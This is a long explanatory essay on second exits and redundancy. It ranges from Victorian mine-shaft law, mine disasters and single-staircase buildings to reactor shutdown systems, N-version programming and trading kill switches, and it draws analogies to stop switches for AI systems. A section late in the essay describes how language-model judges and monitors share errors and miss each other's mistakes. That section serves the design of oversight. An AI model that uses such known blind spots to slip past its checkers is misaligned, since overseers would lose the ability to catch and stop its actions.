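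The distance rule meanwhile became more complicated because each new standard spared the shafts that already existed. When the government changed the measurement to 15 metres in the 1970s, the minimum came to depend on when the sinkers had done their work:

| When the shafts were sunk | Minimum distance between them |
|---|---|
| Before 1 January 1865 | None |
| After that, if begun before 1 January 1888 | 10 feet |
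| Later, but before 1 February 1977 | 45 feet |
| From 1 February 1977 | 15 metres |

The deadline that Parliament gave owners in 1862 still determined the legal position of some shafts more than a century later. It lost its effect in April 1994, when new regulations finished replacing these parts of the 1954 act.

### The 1988 regulations and the law now

The replacement was the Mines (Safety of Exit) Regulations 1988. A post on an investors' forum, *two shafts needed?* (2022), quotes what appears to be official guidance on them. According to this guidance, the regulations set aims that mines had to achieve and covered every kind of mine. The two-outlet rules of 1887 and 1954 had applied only to coal and a few other minerals.

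The requirement for two outlets to the surface remained. With certain exceptions, every place where people worked also needed two marked ways out, so the general rule no longer had a ten-person threshold. The manager had to draw up a scheme to ensure that everyone knew the routes, including in an emergency. Earlier acts had concentrated on whether the exits existed and were passable, but a miner in a dark, smoky passage also had to know which way to go.

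The Mines Regulations 2014 took effect in April 2015 and replaced the 1988 regulations and most of Britain's older mining safety law. They give the main duties to the mine's operator, who must assess and control the hazards of that particular mine. The measurements of 1887 and 1954 and the wording of 1988 are therefore no longer the legal standard for British mines.

The change from fixed measurements to general duties had been gradual. In 1954 Parliament kept a fixed distance between shafts but also required a connecting route that was "reasonably short and reasonably convenient". An inspector can check fifteen yards with a tape, and an owner can hardly dispute the result. But two shafts fifteen yards apart can still flood together or depend on the same boilers. A duty to provide safe exits can cover those dangers if the person responsible recognises them and an inspector can challenge a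 poor decision.

Mine managers in the 1860s often could not make such judgements, but they could follow a rule that required two shafts, whatever its faults. An overman at Blaengwar Colliery in South Wales, where an explosion killed thirteen men in 1861, told the inquest that he could not "read, write, or speak English". Boyd cites him as one of many examples. Formal certificates of competence for managers began only in 1873.

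## What second exits achieved, in mines and buildings

On 12 December 1866, less than two years after the deadline for existing British mines to have two outlets, gas exploded at the Oaks Colliery near Barnsley, in Yorkshire. Another explosion the next day killed rescuers searching for survivors. In all, 361 people died, far more than at Hartley, although the Oaks had more than one shaft. An extra shaft could not help men whom the blast killed outright, or men who breathed the resulting poisonous gas before they could reach an exit.

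### Deaths and escapes after 1862

Disasters of this size make any effect of the two-shaft rule hard to see in the national death toll. If Britain would have had another Hartley every ten years without the rule, the rule saved about 20 lives a year. That is probably an overestimate, since nobody in 1862 could point to an earlier disaster like Hartley. The Oaks explosions killed 18 times that yearly figure in two days.

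The industry and the rest of mining law were also changing. By 1879 collieries directly employed about half a million people, according to Boyd. Even if historians could trace a fall in deaths to the rule, some of that fall might have come from better ventilation rather than easier escape.

A count of miners who found one shaft blocked and left by the other would be more direct evidence. But Victorian records concentrated on accidents and deaths rather than escapes, and no one appears to have published such a count, so the number of lives the rule saved is unknown.

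Inquiries into later disasters are a biased sample, because a second exit that works may prevent the deaths that would have led to an inquiry. They can show what goes wrong when a second exit fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Avondale and Cherry

On 6 September 1869 a fire in the only shaft of the Avondale mine in Pennsylvania spread to the wooden coal-processing building directly above it. The men underground had no other way out, and 110 people died, including two rescuers. As at Hartley, the owners had put one of the mine's most dangerous structures on top of its only exit. The following year Pennsylvania passed a law requiring two outlets, more than seven years after Britain did.

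The coal mine at Cherry, Illinois, had two shafts when a cart of hay for the mules caught fire underground on 13 November 1909. The second shaft contained wooden stairs and carried air. People at the surface reversed the ventilation fan, which drew flames into the second shaft and burned the stairs. The disaster killed 259 people.

The Cherry mine had two exits, but they were not separate enough. More distance between the shafts might not have helped, because the air current carried the fire through the mine's passages. Twenty-one men survived for eight days without reaching an exit, by walling themselves into a refuge from the gas.

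### The ladder at Pike River

Pike River, a coal mine on the West Coast of New Zealand's South Island, nominally had two exits. The main one was the drift, a sloping tunnel 2.3 kilometres long, and the other was a ventilation shaft about 110 metres high, fitted with ladders. On 19 November 2010 a methane explosion killed 29 men. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Commission's Report* describes the ladder climb as exhausting in normal conditions and probably impossible in an emergency.

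In the mid-1990s the company had a better plan, which was to dig two tunnels into the mine. By 2000 it had replaced the second tunnel in its plans with a vertical shaft and an electric hoist, and by 2005 it had replaced the hoist with a ladder. The ladder was meant to serve only until miners could dig another tunnel that people could walk through. In May 2008 a manager told government inspectors that the mine would rely on the ladder for about seven months. The ladder was ready in mid-2009 and was still the only alternative to the drift when the mine exploded well over a year later.

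Neville Rockhouse, the mine's safety manager, opposed using the shaft as an escape route even temporarily. In October 2009 he arranged a test climb. The first two men were healthy volunteers and there was no smoke, but they stopped at the top of the lowest section, 45 metres up, because they doubted they could reach the surface. In March 2010 a group that included the mine's manager and the head of the mines rescue service concluded that the shaft was unsuitable as an exit if the air was unbreathable.

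The government inspector, Kevin Poynter, saw the shaft the next month and also thought it unsuitable for emergencies. But he did not order the company to stop work, because he feared a court would overturn such an order on the grounds that "technically a person could climb up the shaft and exit the mine".

New Zealand's law had become less definite by then. Until 1993 a statute required a second exit. The 1999 regulation that replaced it required employers to take "all practicable steps" to provide suitable and sufficient outlets, and listed the need for two separate outlets among the factors to consider. Poynter's fear is understandable under such a rule, but he could also have argued from the word "suitable", since he had already decided that the shaft was unsuitable. The Pike River Royal Commission thought he should have prohibited work once the company turned to large-scale coal extraction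 in 2010. It blamed his department more than him, because it had not given its inspectors enough time, training or support.

Poynter instead asked the company for a plan and a timetable, which he received on 2 November 2010, 17 days before the explosion. The plan involved 1,400 metres of new underground roadway, which the company expected to take more than 50 weeks. Yet the company predicted that the exit would be ready between June and September 2011, at most 48 weeks after the date of the plan.

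In the explosion, the shaft also became a chimney for flames and poisonous gas, so nobody could have climbed it, however fit. At the foot of a narrower shaft, the mine had a "fresh air base", a short side tunnel with a roll-down curtain and a store of breathing sets. When the underground fan failed, the air reversed direction and drew gas through there too. Rockhouse had earlier proposed buying a proper steel refuge chamber for about $300,000, but the company did not buy one.

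RNZ (2011), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the company's chief executive, Peter Whittall, told the inquiry that the ladder was an emergency exit but not the official secondary exit, and that miners were to go to the fresh air base instead. The commission found that the shaft was still the designated second exit. Neither the ladder nor the base would have protected anyone.

A good second exit would probably not have saved the 29 men at Pike River. The commission concluded that they died at once or very soon afterwards, and the explosion does not seem to have blocked the drift. The disaster is therefore poor evidence that second exits save lives, but very good evidence that a mine can appear to have a usable second exit when it does not. Britain's 1887 act required apparatus for raising and lowering people at each outlet, which would have made a bare ladder much harder to defend.

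### Single staircases in New York

The value of a second exit is easier to measure in buildings than in mines, because building fires are common and thousands of blocks with only one staircase stand in the same cities as other housing.

New York began requiring second exits two years before Britain did so for mines, and for a similar reason. In 1860 a fire in a basement bakery spread up a Manhattan apartment building's only staircase, which was wooden. Firefighters' ladders could not reach above the fourth floor, and ten people died. The city passed its first law on second exits that year but exempted buildings made of materials that do not burn. Most of Europe instead restricted flammable materials and relied on one well-protected staircase.

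Most US building codes now require two staircases in apartment buildings above three storeys. New York City is an exception, allowing a single staircase in buildings of up to six storeys if each floor is small, usually no more than 2,000 square feet. This account comes from *Small Single-Stairway Apartment Buildings Have Strong Safety Record* (2025), a study by the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research organisation, and the Center for Building in North America.

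The researchers collected reports of fatal fires in New York homes between November 2012 and March 2024 from federal databases and the news. They then used property records to work out which fires had happened in modern single-stair buildings of four to six storeys. They estimated how many people lived in each type of building, and for how long, to calculate death rates:

| | Single-stair buildings, 4–6 storeys | All other homes in New York |
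|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 4,440 | 763,393 |
| Estimated years of residence, all occupants combined | 617,801 | 102,489,392 |
| Fatal fires | 2 | 345 |
| Deaths | 3 | 465 |
| Deaths per million people per year | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The difference between the rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.91), but three deaths are too few to establish that the rates are the same. If chance alone explains the variation, three deaths are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 14 per million, or between a fifth and three times the rate in other homes. Two of the three people died in the same fire, which makes the estimate even less certain. By a rough calculation, the researchers would have needed about three and a half times as much data to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the death rate.

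The comparison group is a more serious problem. It includes every other kind of home in the city, many of them old and without sprinklers, rather than only similar buildings with two staircases. Age matters a great deal. *Fire Safety By Building Type and Single Stair* (Rodnyansky, 2025) reports Pew's finding that in 2023 fires killed 0.5 people per million in U.S. apartment buildings built since 2010 and 8.5 per million in those built before 1970.

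A modern building should therefore do much better than the average home, with or without a second staircase. Apartments built since 2000 had about 1.2 deaths per million on Rodnyansky's figures. At that rate, the New York single-stair buildings would have had fewer than one death, but they had three. Two fires could easily be bad luck, and New York may differ from the rest of the country, so this does not show that the buildings are dangerous. Some of them may also be older than "modern" suggests, because the researchers' criteria for single-stair buildings include construction since 1968, while New York has required sprinklers in new apartment buildings only since 1999.

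Even so, the data do not support the statement in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) that single-stair buildings "are as safe as two-stair buildings". Nobody has yet compared the safety of the two in New York.

The researchers' account of the individual fires is more persuasive than the death rates they report. A 73-year-old woman died in a first-floor apartment in Manhattan, in a fire that apparently did not spread to other floors. In Queens, a couple aged 75 and 81 died on the fourth floor of a building illegally divided into extra apartments. The unit had heavy clutter, a candle, a space heater plugged into an extension cord near a bed, and no smoke detector. The researchers found no sign that smoke or fire had entered the staircase in either building, and concluded that a second staircase would probably not have saved anyone.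 They reached the same conclusion about the only death they found in Seattle, which has a similar rule.

This kind of evidence is missing for Victorian mines. It has weaknesses, since the researchers relied on news reports for the Manhattan fire and the fire marshal's report on the Queens fire does not record where the bodies were. But asking whether a blocked exit contributed to each death is a much better test than comparing total deaths.

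### Rescues, smoke and cost

Counting only deaths may also understate the value of a second staircase. Dutch researchers found that between 2001 and 2008 the death rate in the Netherlands' small single-stair blocks was about the same as in the average home, but residents suffered more injuries and firefighters rescued more of them. Relying on the fire brigade instead of a second exit may be acceptable in a city where help arrives within minutes, but the Dutch government wanted residents to be able to get out by themselves. Its consultants estimated that self-closing apartment doors, which keep smoke out of the staircase, would reduce the risk of needing rescue by up to 76 per cent.

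American fire chiefs and firefighters' unions also object to single-stair buildings because a second staircase lets firefighters bring hoses up one while residents come down the other. The National Association of State Fire Marshals wrote in 2024 that single-stair buildings went against decades of research, but Pew's researchers found no studies of second exits in American apartment buildings specifically.

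Firefighters cannot always keep the two staircases separate. In one Manhattan high-rise fire, they propped open a door to the staircase they were using, and smoke killed a man who was probably on his way down it. The building had no public address system to tell him which stairs to use, or to stay at home. A long corridor can also cut residents off from both staircases if it is the only way to reach them. In 19 experiments in a Dutch building, researchers set fire to a sofa in an apartment without sprinklers. Once the door to the corridor was open, smoke filled the corridor within seconds. The 1911 mining clause addressed the same weakness by requiring routes that did not depend on a single tunnel.

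Pew's case for changing the rule depends largely on cost. In a small six-storey building costing $3 million, a second staircase adds 6 to 13 per cent to construction costs. It also takes up around 7 per cent of the floor area, and on narrow plots it can make a new building unprofitable. If people then stay in older apartments, where the risk of dying in a fire is much higher, the rule could leave them less safe. The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how many buildings the rule prevents and where their would-be residents live instead, and the study measures neither.

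### England's second staircases

England is moving in the opposite direction for taller buildings. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people in a London block with one staircase, the government decided to recommend a second staircase in new residential buildings with a storey above 18 metres. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Circular letter Amendments to Approved Document B Fire safety* (2024) gives the starting date as 30 September 2026. *Second staircases in residential buildings* (Mirza, 2026), a lawyer's guide from July, still gives that date.

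The requirement is in official guidance, which developers usually treat as a minimum standard, though for an unusual building they can try to show that another design is safe. Developers had 30 months' notice, about a month more than colliery owners got in 1862. The colliery owners had to provide a second outlet for mines they were already working, but the English change applies only to new buildings, so it does not help residents of existing towers with one staircase.

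In a statement that Parallel Parliament (2024) reproduces, the minister said a second staircase would reduce congestion, give firefighters more access, and give residents another way out if smoke filled the first. He said the 18-metre threshold reflected the views of several expert bodies and fitted existing law and international practice.

The official estimates are much less favourable. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Impact Assessment on the introduction of Second Staircases in residential buildings* (2024) puts the cost at about £2.68 billion and the monetised benefits at £9.1 million, or about a third of a penny for every pound spent. The department valued each death prevented at £2.5 million, so the benefits equal the value of preventing fewer than four deaths.

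To reach this figure, the department first considered a "major incident", in which smoke fills the only staircase and traps people. Consultants modelled how many people would be trapped with one staircase and with two. The department then assumed that a tenth of those trapped would be injured, that a tenth of the injured would die, and that a given new building would have such a fire once in 50,000 years. It made a similar estimate for a "catastrophic incident", in which fire or structural damage spreads rapidly through much of the building, and assumed that this would happen once in a million years.

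The department admits that most of these numbers are guesses. It found "limited evidence" that second staircases reduce deaths or injuries, and had no examples of real fires that closely matched either incident. But the cost far exceeds the benefits even under its most favourable assumptions, which raise the benefits to £72.4 million, about 3.4 per cent of the cost. On the central estimate, the benefits would have to be nearly 300 times as large to equal the cost.

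Large evacuations are rare. Between 2010 and 2022, nobody had to be evacuated in about 95 per cent of fires in buildings of four or more storeys, and only four fires led to the evacuation of more than 100 people. Flats have walls and doors designed to contain a fire, so residents elsewhere in the building are usually advised to stay put. A second staircase becomes important when that advice is wrong.

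The department argued that ministers should not decide on these figures alone. The estimate leaves out the lasting psychological harm, expensive repairs to other buildings and trouble in the insurance and housing markets that a disaster like Grenfell causes. These effects are a good reason to spend more on preventing such fires than the deaths alone would justify. But they are an equally good reason to spend more on sprinklers, safer cladding and better inspection. To justify the second staircase, the government would need to show that it prevents disasters those measures would miss.

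The case for a second staircase is strongest in the tallest buildings. The department expected one to prevent nearly 11 deaths per major incident in buildings above 50 metres, but only 0.004 in those between 18 and 30 metres, because almost everyone there could get out by the first staircase in time. Lowering the proposed threshold from 30 metres to 18 added about £1.2 billion to the cost and only £0.8 million to the benefits.

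This pattern also makes the American and English policies easier to reconcile. New York allows a single staircase only in fairly low buildings with few apartments, much as the 1887 mining act allowed a single exit for no more than twenty people. England requires a second staircase from about seven storeys, roughly where New York's allowance ends. Unlike the men at Hartley, residents in both countries usually have sprinklers, fire-resistant walls and a fire brigade nearby, so a second staircase adds protection only when several other defences have failed.

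## When a second path helps: lessons from reactors, software and trading

A second exit is most useful when it still works after the first one fails. Reliability engineers can estimate how much protection a pair of paths loses when some events disable both. Their method applies to mines, switches, computer programs and reactor shutdown systems.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose each of two paths fails with probability p when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, both paths fail with probability p². With p = 0.01, each path fails once in 100 attempts, and both fail together once in 10,000.

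Most real pairs share some weaknesses. The beta-factor model allows for this by assuming that a fraction β of each path's failures comes from causes that disable both paths. The probability that both fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081, which add up to about 0.00108. The pair therefore fails about one-ninth as often as a single path, while two independent paths would fail one-hundredth as often.

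Shared causes make up 93 per cent of the remaining risk in this example. A third path with the same shared weakness would reduce the total only to about 0.00100, while halving β would reduce it to 0.00059. Once a system has two paths, separating them further is usually better than adding a third.

Engineers can estimate p by testing one path many times, but β is harder to estimate because reliable equipment rarely fails in pairs, which leaves few joint failures to count. β also depends on the event. For the fire that spread to both shafts at Cherry, it was close to 1. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry has led the work on this problem, starting with an American reactor safety study in 1975.

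### Unwanted stops and voting

A stop path can also fail by halting a system that should have kept running. If either of two switches can stop the system, a fault in either one can cause an unwanted stop. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring both switches to agree, but then a single dead switch prevents a needed stop.

The table compares the usual arrangements, assuming that each switch has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed and a 0.01 chance of triggering an unwanted stop over some period, and that the switches share no causes of failure.

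| What stops the system | Chance of failing to stop | Chance of an unwanted stop |
|---|---|---|
| A single switch | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two switches | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two switches | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three switches | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Two-of-three voting does well on both counts (the exact formula is 3p² − 2p³), but it needs a third switch and a reliable way to count the votes. It also doesn't prevent failures that have a shared cause. With β = 0.1, its chance of failing to stop the system rises to about 0.0012, slightly above the 0.00108 for two switches that can each stop it alone.

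Parliament could require a second mine exit without worrying about false alarms, because a miner who leaves by the second shaft unnecessarily does little harm. Lawmakers who require a second stop switch for an AI system do have to worry about false alarms, particularly if hospitals or banks depend on the system. Good exit paths would also limit the harm here, because an unwanted stop does less damage when people can carry on without the system.

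### Salem, 1983

A reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, normally pushes or drops control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. At Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, electric power held the rods out of the core. The current passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would cut the power and drop the rods.

On 22 February 1983, and again three days later, the protection system signalled for a scram (an emergency shutdown), but neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) account, describes this as the first time an American commercial reactor had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged.

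The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to poor maintenance of the relays that should have opened the breakers when the automatic signal cut the relays' voltage. Both breakers used the same type of relay, and both relays had worn out from the same neglect. The hand switch could still open the same breakers because it also energised a separate device in each one, the shunt trip, which the automatic signal did not use.

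The success of the manual path also hid the failure of the automatic one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, instruments and computer records showed on 22 February that the breakers had not opened, but nobody at the plant realised it. Staff restarted the reactor with its automatic shutdown still broken. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

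The NRC then required plants with this kind of breaker to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. Many of its other demands concerned people and procedures. Owners had to analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting, test safety equipment after maintenance, and test each way of opening the breakers separately. They had already received bulletins and a circular about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981.

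When NRC analysts assess a badly maintained component, they raise their estimate of the chance that it will fail. They now also raise the estimated chance that its duplicates will fail with it, since those may have been neglected too. The NRC has found that this second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk.

### The American rule on failed scrams

American regulators had worried about a failed scram since the mid-1960s. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, writes that the industry resisted and the two sides spent the 1970s exchanging studies. Failures were so rare that there was little evidence to settle the argument. In a letter after Salem, the NRC acknowledged "substantial uncertainties" in the industry's estimates of how often a reactor would fail to shut down.

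An earlier review by NRC staff estimated that failed scrams with potentially serious consequences would occur about twice every 10,000 reactor-years, or once every 50 years across 100 reactors. The staff wanted to cut that to one per million reactor-years, a 200-fold reduction. They considered a second, different scram system but had seen no completely acceptable design, so they recommended equipment to limit the consequences of a failed scram instead. Under the beta-factor model, a second system could have met their target only if fewer than one in 200 of the first system's failures also disabled the second.

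The NRC adopted a rule in June 1984, 16 months after Salem. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, section 50.62 of title 10. It requires different equipment for different types of reactor:

- Pressurised water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox must have a second scram system that is "diverse" from the first, meaning that it works differently.
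- Boiling water reactors must have a diverse way to insert the control rods, a system that can pump a neutron-absorbing boron solution into the reactor, and equipment that automatically stops the pumps circulating the coolant.
- All pressurised water reactors must have diverse equipment that automatically starts the emergency water supply and shuts down the turbine.

A failure at Salem helped bring about the rule. Because Salem's reactors were Westinghouse pressurised water reactors, the rule required equipment there to help the reactor withstand a failed scram, but not a second scram system. The case for exit paths in AI is similar, since they also prepare for a stop that does not work.

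The rule also requires the diverse equipment to be separate from the "sensor output" onwards, so the two systems may share sensors. A faulty sensor could then give both a false reading. A law requiring two stop paths for an AI system would likewise need to specify where separation begins, because two switches are of little use if both depend on the same faulty alarm.

Owners of existing reactors had to propose timetables and justify any that ran beyond the second refuelling after July 1984. Reactors generally refuelled every year or 18 months, so their owners had roughly as much time as British colliery owners did after 1862.

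### Two ways to stop a CANDU reactor

Canada's CANDU reactors, which use heavy water to slow neutrons, are an example of more thorough separation. If the coolant boils or leaks away, the chain reaction can speed up, so they need a fast and very dependable shutdown.

The first shutdown system drops solid rods containing cadmium, a neutron absorber, into the core from above. The second injects a liquid absorber, gadolinium nitrate, through horizontal nozzles in the side. Each system has its own sensors and its own two-of-three voting. If a warped channel jams the rods or a valve sticks in the liquid system, the other system can still work.

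Canadian regulators expect each of a reactor's two shutdown systems to be available at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If the two were fully independent, both would be unavailable only a millionth of the time. If just 1 per cent of failures were common to both, the figure would be about 11 times as high. Even physically different systems can fail together, for example if the designers of both misjudged how fast an accident would develop.

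### Separately written programs

Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, unlike duplicate machines, which may wear out at different times. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Separate teams would write programs to the same specification, and a computer would run them all and use the majority answer.

Engineers were already using pairs of programs in the 1980s. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement disconnected the system that moved the wing flaps. In both cases either program could cause a stop, which was acceptable because trains could safely wait at a red signal and the crew could land the aircraft without the flap system.

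The method depends on separately written programs making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

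Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Different training did not prevent this, since students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one failed to handle the case where the angle between them was 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

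Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment did have limitations, since most of the programmers had little professional experience and the programs were short. But the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others. In their original paper, Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

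Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently in extremely reliable systems. If a program fails once in a billion hours, a tester would wait more than 100,000 years on average to see one failure. For such systems, engineers have to look for shared parts and shared assumptions instead of counting joint failures.

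### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI makes extra versions of a program easier to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents from five suppliers, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

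Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with AI agents.

The average doesn't show that voting removed the unusual mistakes but left a common one almost unchanged. One very bad program accounted for over half of all the individual failures, and two good programs could always outvote it. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, because at least two of their members shared a mistake. Many of the agents had made the common mistake of enclosing three points with the circle that passes through all of them, even when a smaller circle would have enclosed them.

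Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems in all. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, combining them achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

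### Using one AI model to check another

Developers often use one language model to evaluate another's output, and might use one to decide when to stop another. Such a check helps only if the second model detects the first one's mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs.

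A model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right about 92 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

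If two judges each have an error rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, this is about 0.048. The second judge would therefore repeat about 60 per cent of the first judge's mistakes and catch the other 40 per cent. An independent judge of the same quality would catch 92 per cent.

A less capable model may catch more of a leading model's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also tested small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These were right only about 66 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. By a similar rough calculation, one of them would catch about 55 per cent of a leading model's mistakes, but it would also dispute about a third of that model's correct decisions. As a stop switch it would cause frequent unwanted stops, though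 it might be useful for choosing cases for a person to review.

Adding more judges has limited value. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could never raise that above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

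Kohli's questions were often ambiguous, and an "error" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings. But the problem also appears where the right answer is clearer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting gave no way to tell which model that was.

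These experiments measured ordinary mistakes on test questions. They did not measure how often two models would overlook the same dangerous action, or whether one attack could mislead both, so their correlations cannot simply be used as β for a real stop path. They do show that choosing a second model from a different company is weak evidence of independence. A check that does not use a language model, such as a fixed spending limit or a person with a separate source of information, is less likely to share the first model's mistakes.

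### When more safeguards reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. His main example was guards at nuclear sites. Each new guard may deter thieves, but is also another person who could steal nuclear material or help someone else steal it. If one guard in 1,000 would do either, a team of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a guard.

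Physical safeguards can add hazards as well. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy sometimes makes hardware less reliable because it adds parts that can fail. At Hartley, digging the escape route to the Mill Pit increased the risk of a flood.

Sagan also warned that people take less care when they believe someone else is watching, and that organisations take more risks when they feel protected. The Shields Committee had complained in 1843 that safety lamps encouraged such risk-taking. Some supporters of N-version programming came close to recommending it, arguing that each program could be less reliable if several of them voted. One proposal was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

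One reply is that these are reasons to design a second path carefully rather than to do without one. At Salem, the hand switch kept the failure of both breakers from becoming worse. The plant's owners could have addressed the resulting complacency by checking after each shutdown which path had worked, as the NRC later required. A named person can be responsible for each path, so nobody assumes a colleague is looking after it.

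Law can also limit the temptation to take more risks. Britain's 1954 mining act did this by requiring normal work to stop within a shift if either exit failed. A similar rule for AI could restrict how a company uses a system while one of its stop paths is out of order.

Sagan's point about guards is harder to answer for stop switches, because giving more people the power to halt an AI system also lets more people disrupt it, by mistake or on purpose. Requiring two people to agree would reduce that danger but make a necessary stop slower and less certain. Sagan did not oppose all redundancy, and one can reasonably conclude from his argument that, before adding another switch, planners should estimate both the risk of an unwarranted stop and the risk that a necessary one fails or comes too late.

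### Stop functions in financial trading

Financial regulators already require stop switches for some software. A failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software sent millions of mistaken orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router ran on eight servers. A technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held code the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on that old code. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server sent orders to the market repeatedly because it no longer kept count of the shares it had already bought or sold.

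Having eight servers did not help, because a single faulty one could send orders to the market without the others' agreement. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but the old code on those servers then began sending mistaken orders too.

Knight Capital had missed several chances to stop sooner. Its systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the fault to a group of staff before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could block orders. The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

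An American rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders. Knight Capital had reviewed its controls and its chief executive had signed a certificate, but the reviewers had mainly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule.

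European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 are more specific about stopping. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at every trading venue it uses. The regulation calls this a "kill functionality".

In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, clarified that a firm may use a combination of switches and procedures rather than a single button, provided that one decision by the firm can withdraw all of its orders or any part of them. A firm with a unified system could have one button at the top, but ESMA also mentions gradual procedures to avoid disorderly markets. A large firm that suddenly withdraws every order can harm other traders, so ESMA had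 to consider that harm as well as the speed of stopping.

A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires the trading venue to have a second stop function. The venue must be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders if the firm asks, if the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after the venue or a national regulator has suspended the firm. It must also be able to suspend a firm's access on its own initiative. The two stop functions have different owners and run on different computers, so a fault inside the firm would not necessarily disable both. But they are not fully independent, because a venue that waits for the firm to ask depends on the firm noticing the problem.

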